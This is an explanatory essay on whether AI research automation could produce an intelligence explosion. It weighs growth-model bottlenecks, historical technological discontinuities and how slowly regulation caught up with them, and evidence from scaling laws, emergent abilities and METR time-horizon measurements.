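AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a larger workforce does not come with more chips. How much this matters depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute. If it is above 1, researchers can largely make up for scarce compute by choosing and designing their experiments better. If it is below 1, scarce compute eventually limits progress no matter how many researchers are added.

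Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the conditions for an explosion when the stock of chips is fixed. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires only that *r* be above 1, as before. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion also requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. With a negative β, human researchers alone could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

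At an elasticity of exactly 1, extra labour still helps, but only in proportion to labour's share of the research input. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about one-third, and multiplying their estimates of *r* by it brings them all below 1. In the fast case above, this correction lengthens the time for nine doublings from 17 months to more than 23 years.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and they measured how much the companies increased compute per employee in response. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes an explosion possible.

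They then assumed that researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that a single test became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. On this assumption, the estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

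Both estimates are unreliable. They rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, a ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. With a fixed ratio, the number of full-sized experiments a company can run never changes in the data, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Their first estimate drops to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently.

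Better software might relieve the shortage of compute by reducing how much each experiment needs. But it also makes the largest training runs more efficient, so developers may use the savings to train still larger models. If experiments have to grow in proportion to those models, a company can run only as many as before. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way, because researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones.

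A shortage of compute could also prevent an infinite explosion but still allow progress to be compressed. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers an elasticity of about 0.83, slightly below the threshold of 1. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could then speed up software progress at most about 30-fold, which is enough to fit two and a half years of progress into a month. This maximum speed-up depends heavily on how far the elasticity is below 1. With equal weights on labour and compute, the same formula gives a maximum of only 2-fold if the elasticity is 0.5.

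Besides the compute used for experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the compute that runs the AI researchers and the compute that trains their successors. A shortage of either could slow progress. The paper treats data as a separate input. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. Models can generate their own practice material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but biology may depend on slow and expensive laboratory results.

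### Tasks that people still have to do

The standard model assumes that AI does all the research. If people still have to do part of it, that part can limit how fast the research goes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, including 10 days of work that people must do themselves. If AI finished everything else instantly, the project would be ten times as fast, and adding another million copies of the AI would not speed it up further. A hundredfold speed-up would require cutting the human part to one day.

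The growth model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology. Better technology increases the amount of research AI can do with each unit of compute, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks depend on one another, extra labour on the automated tasks cannot fully make up for a shortage on the rest. The model covers only the replacement of human labour by AI and leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training.

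*When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek, studies a wider loop in which AI does research on both software and hardware. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, fast enough automation of both could in principle trigger an explosion even though some tasks remain hard to automate. This supports a software-only explosion less than it may seem to, because the loop also relies on new hardware, which arrives slowly.

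The result also doesn't settle which research tasks will resist automation longest or how much they will slow the others, and nobody has good data on either. Writing code is already largely automated at some companies, but choosing a research direction or noticing that an experiment measured the wrong thing could take much longer to automate. Progress might become self-sustaining while humans still do some of the research, so the level of partial automation at which that happens matters too.

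### Limits to parallel work

A thousand researchers cannot finish in a day what one researcher does in a thousand days if each step depends on the result of the one before. The exponent λ allows for some duplicated effort, but it sets no maximum on how much research can happen at once.

The omission produces absurd results when the workforce jumps suddenly. Suppose full automation replaced thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones, a thousandfold increase. With λ at 1.40, progress would immediately become about 16,000 times as fast, and software quality would double in roughly 12 minutes. Chan and colleagues avoid this in their example by starting from today's pace. Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on its first GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for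 their experiments.

The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a different equation, which Ho and Whitfill describe, and developed the theory in *The bounded parallelizability of R&D* (2026). In his equation, the quality of existing software limits how much extra research can achieve at any moment. Adding researchers helps less and less as they approach that limit, and they have to improve the software to raise it. If the limit rises in proportion to software quality, progress can become a very fast exponential but cannot reach infinity. The equation is more realistic, but its parameters are even harder to estimate from existing data.

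### Delay between rounds

Training a new model takes time, however many researchers are waiting for it. Ord shows that if each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, capability stays finite at every date, however large the gains become, because only a limited number of rounds fit into a year and each adds a finite amount. Capability could become infinite by some date only if the rounds shortened so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. In that case, even a small fixed gain per round would be enough.

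Ord doubts that rounds can shrink that far. AI might rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but improving the main stage of training takes months, and replacing the machines that print advanced chips could take decades. The shortest rounds improve only a small part of the system, so their gains probably run out unless the rest improves too.

He thinks progress could plausibly begin as an exponential at human speed, then accelerate as AI takes over more of the work and each round of improvement gets shorter. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, progress would settle into a much faster exponential, and later level off as the system approaches some limit. The acceleration is temporary on this account, but the fast exponential that follows could be just as hard for people to supervise.

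Li and colleagues add a fixed delay to the standard equation, so the size of the workforce depends on how good the software was some months earlier. They prove that any such delay prevents software quality from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth is still extremely fast. With a three-month delay and the values in Chan and colleagues' example, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software that had improved 16-fold would reach 256-fold about six months later, and about 65,000-fold six months after that.

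The proof applies only if all the feedback passes through the delay. Developers might avoid part of the delay, for example by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of training a new one. A fixed delay also guarantees supervisors some time between rounds, but in this model each round brings a bigger improvement than the last.

### Why the models give no date

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population data, as Li and colleagues recall. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. It fit the past data well but did not predict that population growth would begin to slow within a decade after it was published.

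Much smaller choices change the dates from AI models. Li and colleagues calculate that, with the same values of λ and β, the standard equation reaches infinity after 16.65 months if a "4.5-month doubling time" describes the initial growth rate, and after 19 months if it describes how long the first doubling takes. Economists have also tested equations like this mainly on economies that grow by a few percent a year, and growth in an intelligence explosion would be far faster.

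The point at which improvement stops is just as uncertain. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) after AI takes over AI research. At the recent pace of about one order of magnitude a year, from chips and software combined, that is 6 to 16 years of progress. The nine doublings in the fast case add up to less than three orders of magnitude, so on these assumptions they would end long before software reached its limits. But efficiency is only one kind of progress. Ord points out that AI could have unlimited effective compute and still do poorly in fields where nobody can score its answers reliably.

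The models are more useful for identifying what to measure. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each team improves its software, which would show how much a shortage of chips slows researchers. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Another experiment would separate the gains that come from better data from those that come from better algorithms.

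The most informative of these tests would need as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to report how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. With those figures, researchers could better estimate *r* and how far labour can replace compute, without waiting for full automation.

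## What past technological transitions show

The growth models depend on numbers that nobody has measured well, so people on every side of the dispute also argue from history. Records of older technologies show how often progress jumped and how long people took to use and control new inventions.

### How often progress jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from building heights to the strength of explosives. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers first collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced in a sudden jump, using acquaintances, questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty, and image searches for abrupt graphs. They then picked cases that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data.

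They measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the jump counts as 95 years. Where earlier progress was exponential, they compared the new point with an exponential curve instead. They called a jump "robust" if, in their judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation of it would have reached the new point.

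Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one jump equal to more than a century of progress. In 12 of the 38 (32%), at least one such jump was robust.

The 32% is more like an upper limit than an average, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had no reason to favour sudden progress, read about each one and judged that 19 had made jumps, 12 of them large. He assumed that about a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which suggests that somewhat fewer than one technology in ten ever makes a large, robust jump. This figure rests on one person's quick judgements, but it is probably a better starting point than 32%. Such a jump is very unlikely in any single year, since AI Impacts' trends had on average about one per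 thousand years.

Two of the 38 trends were about AI, and neither had a jump of ten or more years' progress. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of earlier entries, though the contest had been running for only two years.

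### What caused the jumps

Ten events account for all the large, robust jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looks into the likely reasons for each.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 | First of a rapid series of taller pyramids |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 | One engineer's ambition |
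| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | about 2,100 | Electric signals replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | about 1,300 | The first cable had failed after about a month |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | about 230 | Germany wanted to frighten Paris from 75 miles away |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | about 350 | Aircraft at last had the range |
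| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 | New design theory and a very busy crossing |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Energy per kilogram of explosive | about 7,000 | A new source of energy |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 | Rockets at last had the range |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | A new family of materials |

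The first nonstop transatlantic flight is the most instructive case for AI. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. But aircraft didn't have the range until 1919, and their speed kept rising until then. The two pilots who made the crossing that year averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped suddenly even though aircraft had improved gradually.

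Something similar could happen in AI research. A system that cannot finish a research project without help does not change the record for unaided projects. By the time it can reliably finish one, it may already work many times faster than a person. But such a jump need not be a surprise. Grace points out that anyone who had tracked the speed of rockets separately could have predicted the 1957 jump.

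Many of the trends were also poor measures of what people wanted. The *Great Eastern*, for example, never filled its holds and lost money for years. Trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the smaller and less certain ones, while trends in other measures averaged 0.7.

Some jumps began a period of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors went from rising 0.41 degrees a year to rising 5.7 degrees a year. Other jumps were followed by little progress. After the pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Grace calls the link between jumps and faster growth a quick observation that needs checking.

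### The atomic bomb

People who expect a sudden jump in AI often mention nuclear energy. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) explains that Yudkowsky's comparison of AI with a reactor is about the chain reaction, not the separate jump in the power of explosives.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures the jump to nuclear weapons by the energy an explosive releases per kilogram, compared with TNT. This figure rose from about 0.5 for early gunpowder to about 2 for the best chemical explosives of the 1940s, two doublings in roughly a thousand years. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki reached about 4,500, even counting the weight of the whole device. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 more doublings, or 5,500 years of progress at the earlier rate of 500 years per doubling. With fuller data AI Impacts gets about 7,000 years, and other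 ways of estimating the earlier trend give more than 3,000.

The jump in explosive power was so large because of the energy source, not the chain reaction. Splitting atomic nuclei releases enormously more energy than rearranging molecules, so almost any fission bomb would have been far more powerful than earlier bombs.

The first nuclear weapons may not have brought a sudden drop in the cost of explosive power. Building one more early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while TNT itself cost about $10,400. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project over the bombs built by 1946 raises the nuclear figure to about $111,000. These numbers are rough, and the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. The forum post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950 nuclear weapons could cause the same destruction as firebombing at about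 a tenth of the cost.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because so many people are trying to improve them. This fits Christiano's argument that heavy investment in AI will fill in the intermediate steps. But investors could hardly have done this for the bomb because, according to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, physicists mostly did not think a bomb plausible until about 1939.

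Heavy investment can also make smooth progress extremely fast. Radar went through several versions during the Second World War, each better than the last. Sempere still counts it as a discontinuity, because state funding made the whole sequence so quick, and German submarines became much less effective once the Allies deployed it. Under a more careful definition, this would be rapid continuous progress. One of his readers objected that the shape of the curve hardly matters and proposed asking whether the change happened faster than the people it affected could decide how to respond. European ships may have improved gradually, but the change was sudden for the Aztecs, who had not seen the earlier versions.

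### From invention to use

The electrification of American factories is the standard example of slow diffusion. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how earlier factories used a single steam engine or water wheel to turn a long shaft under the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. The shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use.

Factory owners probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. For years most of them replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually each machine had one. Most of the benefit came from reorganising the factory, which took much longer than buying a motor.

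Electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. By 1929, according to Devine, they supplied 78%. David (1990) used this history in *The Dynamo and the Computer* to explain why computers had by then done little for measured productivity.

The gains then came quickly. For about three decades, American manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that this ratio grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with electricity is therefore good evidence for a long delay, but with electricity a sudden rise followed.

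Other technologies have spread slowly too. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo), a later study of 31 technologies, put the average at 41 years. The lag was 75 years for rail freight, 49 for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

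Part of this fall is an artifact of the data. Fink and colleagues' figures end in 2023, so a technology invented in 2009 can be in the sample only if its lag was 14 years or less. For 4G, they also counted everyone who lived within reach of a network, whether or not those people used it. Some fairly recent technologies have still been slow to spread, with lags of 37 years for electric cars and 56 for solar power.

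AI has spread quickly among individuals and more slowly among firms. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 800 million people used it every week, about a tenth of the world's population. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share that used AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4% in autumn 2023 to between 9% and 10% in summer 2025. Neither figure measures how much anyone's work has changed. The survey counts a firm that uses AI to draft a few letters the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI. In the same way, a factory was using electricity even if it had only installed one electric motor to turn its old shafts.

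### Acceleration over centuries

The world economy has accelerated far more than most single technologies. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson divided its history into eras of roughly steady growth. In the rounded figures he has used since, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years in the hunter-gatherer era, every 900 years in the farming era, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Farming made growth about 280 times faster, and industry made it another 60 times faster. A third speedup of similar size would cut the doubling time to somewhere between three weeks and three months.

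Two changes in the growth rate are too few to establish a pattern, and the figures for prehistory are guesses based mainly on population. This evidence doesn't imply that there will be a third change, or that AI would cause it. But anyone who regards growth of a few per cent a year as normal is generalising from about two centuries.

In the industrial era, steady progress has required more and more effort. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but sustaining that pace came to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, progress per researcher has halved about every 13 years. The growth models represent this increasing difficulty with β.

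The chip figures can support either side, although sceptics cite these findings as evidence that AI progress will slow down. Over roughly four decades, transistor density doubled about 20 times, while the effort needed for each doubling doubled only about four times. If every doubling of density had also doubled the number of researchers, the workforce would have grown much faster than the difficulty, and progress would have accelerated. Chips could not do research, so this feedback did not occur. In the whole economy, by contrast, each percentage point of growth has come to require about 41 times as much research since the 1930s, while productivity has only roughly tripled, so the same feedback would have faded. Whether AI progress accelerates depends on which case AI research resembles.

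A trend can also stop accelerating long before the totals fall below the forecast. Von Foerster's 1960 formula for world population reaches infinity in November 2026. The percentage growth rate peaked in the 1960s, as families in much of the world began to have fewer children, but at the start of 1990 the population was still above the formula's figure, at about 5.3 billion compared with 5.0 billion. Someone who checked only the totals would have noticed the slowdown about thirty years late. The formula gives 6.9 billion for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion people, and 96 billion for 2025, nearly 12 times too many.

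The size of British warships followed a similar curve in the nineteenth century, one that reached infinity in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early, instead of about 400. But the acceleration ended with the *Great Eastern*, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. For AI, this is a reason to track the growth rate and check whether better systems are still speeding up the work that produces them, because a curve fitted to past capabilities can continue to fit well even after that speedup has stopped.

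### How long supervision took to catch up

Robert Fulton started the first commercially successful American steamboat service in 1807. Within ten years, exploding boilers had begun to kill passengers, and engineers disagreed about why they burst. In the 1830s the federal government paid the Franklin Institute to investigate. Congress passed a law in 1838 that required regular inspections but did not specify what inspectors should test or what standard a boiler had to meet, and the explosions continued. A second law in 1852 introduced pressure tests, a limit on working pressure, licences for engineers and a federal inspection service.

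Effective rules therefore arrived 45 years after the technology and 14 years after the first attempt at regulation, and they did not end the disasters. In 1865 the boilers of the badly overloaded *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people.

Regulation came more quickly in aviation. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the United States began to license pilots and certify aircraft under a 1926 law. Over the following decades, regulators gained staff, accident investigators and the power to ground aircraft, which let them respond much faster to any one fault.

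Even so, a serious fault can take years to fix. On 29 October 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after flight-control software, acting on faulty sensor data, repeatedly pushed its nose down. American regulators warned pilots within about ten days. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, and authorities around the world grounded the type. They had a good idea of the cause, and the fault was largely in software, but the United States did not approve a correction and let the aircraft fly again until November 2020, almost 25 months after the first crash. In that time, AI capability would grow about 12-fold if it doubled every 7 months, and more than 70-fold if it doubled every 4 months.

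Supervision has sometimes come early, as it did for genetic engineering. Scientists first moved genes between organisms with modern methods in 1973. The next year a group of them called for a pause in the riskiest experiments. In 1975 researchers met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines. It helped that only a few laboratories could do the work and that many of them depended on the same agency for money. A few organisations also dominate frontier AI, but they compete for customers and investors. The biologists also chose to slow down, so their case is weak evidence about what happens when nobody does.

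### How far AI resembles these technologies

Workers had to build and install every electric motor, whereas a developer can copy a finished AI model at almost no cost and give every user of an online service the new version on the same day. The 40-year lags in the diffusion studies therefore probably overstate how long AI takes to reach people who already have computers and phones. But people still have to make the chips and build the power stations needed to run the copies, and the slow spread of solar power and electric cars is a better guide to how long that takes.

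Firms will probably change more slowly than their software. Factory owners took decades to learn how to arrange a building around electric motors, and a hospital or bank that adopts AI has to work out who checks the output and who is liable for mistakes. Unlike electric motors, AI could help with the redesign, but managers, staff and courts would still have to accept it.

Past technological transitions are least comparable to AI progress if AI takes over research. People did the research behind every jump in AI Impacts' data and throughout the decades covered by Bloom and colleagues' figures. Sempere says his estimates may apply only while humans do the research. An AI research workforce might grow in months, and historical rates would then be a poor guide to the speed of progress.

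History is more useful as a guide to supervision, because many of the causes of delay remain. Congress passed an effective boiler law only after repeated disasters, and legislators still often act only after visible harm. AI could help people find faults and write corrections faster. But much of the 737 MAX delay came after investigators had found a likely cause, while engineers, pilots and governments worked out whether they could trust the repair.

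Copying also changes what supervisors can learn from accidents. Boilers burst one at a time, so inspectors could study one explosion before most other boilers failed. A flaw in an AI model is in every copy from the day of release, and the same request may trigger it anywhere. The developer can correct all the copies it controls just as quickly, but it can't correct copies that others have downloaded from a public release.

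## What scaling laws and capability measurements show

Systematic measurements of general-purpose language models go back only about seven years. That record is much shorter than those for ships or explosives, but it covers AI itself, including the period when AI began to help with research. Some of the curves are very smooth and others jump, and much of the difference comes from what researchers chose to measure.

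### Scaling laws

The smoothest curves show a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model predicts each token in a passage from the tokens before it. If the model gives the correct token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Researchers average this loss over many tokens.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls very regularly as developers add compute, data and parameters (the model's internal numbers). A tenfold increase in well-used compute cut the loss by about 11%. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a more accurate formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

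L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text, because no model can predict text perfectly.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Their formula for predicting loss gives 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla.

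This small fall in loss came with a rise from 60% to 67.5% on a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. A scaling law forecasts only loss, so predicting that rise, or the subjects in which the model would improve, takes separate evidence linking loss to particular skills.

Skills can also improve greatly while the loss hardly changes. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, though they are almost three years apart. Over the same period the time horizon of OpenAI's models rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours, a 90-fold increase. Most of that progress came from later stages of training, especially those that produced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

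The flat stretch may be partly a measurement artefact, because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens during those years and tested them on a small amount of text. Ord also suspects that the graph's shape comes from the measurement. Since GPT-5.3, the loss has been falling quickly again.

### Skills that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, listed dozens of apparent jumps in ability. It defined an ability as emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply.

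Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied the next year in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer to a sum right with the same probability, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is that probability to the tenth power.

| Single digits correct | Complete answers correct |
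|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A researcher who scored each digit of a model's answers separately would see steady improvement. One who gave credit only when the whole answer was correct would see almost no improvement until the model got about four digits in five right, and then a steep climb. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that, on a large collection of benchmarks, more than 92% of supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

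The jump is still real for anyone who needs the complete answer. In many long projects, as in the ten-digit sum, one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. The reply is more useful for prediction, because someone who had tracked accuracy on individual digits could have anticipated the jump.

Later studies support parts of both positions. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tests models do no better than guessing until their pretraining loss falls below a certain value, even under scoring rules that give partial credit. The same year Schaeffer and others explained why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. A score depends on the probability the model gives each wrong answer as well as the right one, and the wrong answers' probabilities change less regularly with scale.

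In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when ordinary models would begin to succeed at it. In some cases this worked for models with up to four times as much compute. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute for the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, so predictions that far ahead would give developers a little under a year's warning. Developers would have to know in advance which ability to test for.

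### METR's time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant experience on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as the human completion time rises. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

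*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of the results: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, which it calls Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling time depends on where the calculation starts:

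| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The trend has clearly become steeper. But the table doesn't show that it is still getting steeper, because a single speed-up around 2024 would produce the same pattern.

The newest measurements are the least certain. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. A 20% cut is a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the recent pace.

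The sampling error is much larger. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, the central estimates imply a doubling every 3.4 months. The doubling time over those 14 months was nearly 5 months if the true figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, and about 2 months if the true figure was 66 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

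The longer trend is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats METR's analysis with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all tasks alike shifts the whole line without changing its slope. The slope could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest. Nobody outside METR has the data to check this.

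A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

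This makes some of the rise during 2024 look less impressive, because the leading models crossed the easy stretch that year. It does not explain the rise since o1, which has been almost entirely above 30 minutes.

A separate series, *WeirdML Time Horizons*, fits a single curve to models from June 2023 to February 2026, with no sudden break. This evidence is weaker because language models estimated how long the tasks would take people.

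### How quickly one task becomes feasible

METR's curves imply that whole classes of work will become possible more gradually than a horizon that doubles every few months may suggest. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on the original task set, the figure METR's David Rein discusses in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Its horizon at 80% success was only 27 minutes.

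Those two numbers fix the slope of the curve. At 50% the odds of success are 1 to 1, and at 80% they are 4 to 1. Since 289 is 10.7 times 27, or 3.42 doublings, it takes 3.42 doublings of the horizon to make the odds on a given task four times as good. Going from 10% success to 90% means going from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 9 to 1, an 81-fold improvement. Since 81 is 4 to the power 3.17, this takes

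3.17 × 3.42 ≈ 10.8 doublings

At 89 days per doubling, that is 2.6 years. At four months per doubling, it is 3.6 years.

On the same curve, Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed 10% of the time at tasks that take a person about 200 hours, or five working weeks. If the trend continued, models would succeed at such tasks 90% of the time sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2029.

This extrapolation assumes the slope stays the same and extends the curve far beyond METR's tasks. The curve is also an average over tasks of similar length, so AI could go from failing at one five-week project to completing it routinely within a few months, while still failing at others of the same length.

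### A survey of ordinary work

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) measured progress on a much wider range of work. They started with the tasks in the US Department of Labor's job descriptions and used GPT-4 to select those on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. This gave 6,648 tasks and 12,078 concrete examples of them, most of which take people 1 to 10 hours. For each example, five models from a pool of 41 wrote an answer. People with experience of the work then rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

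The models passed this test 60% of the time, and making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved about as much on long tasks as on short ones. Mertens and colleagues call this a "rising tide", in contrast to the "crashing waves" they see in METR's results. According to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), METR found that models go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding "in just a few years".

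Oddly, Mertens and colleagues report a shorter doubling time than METR does. The length of task that models can do at a fixed success rate doubles every 2.7 months in their data. The explanation lies in the slopes:

| | METR, Claude Opus 4.5 | Mertens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the odds of success when a task is twice as long | 33% | 8% |
| Doubling time of task length | 2.9 months | 2.7 months |
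| Time for one task to go from 10% to 90% success | 2.6 years | about 12 years |

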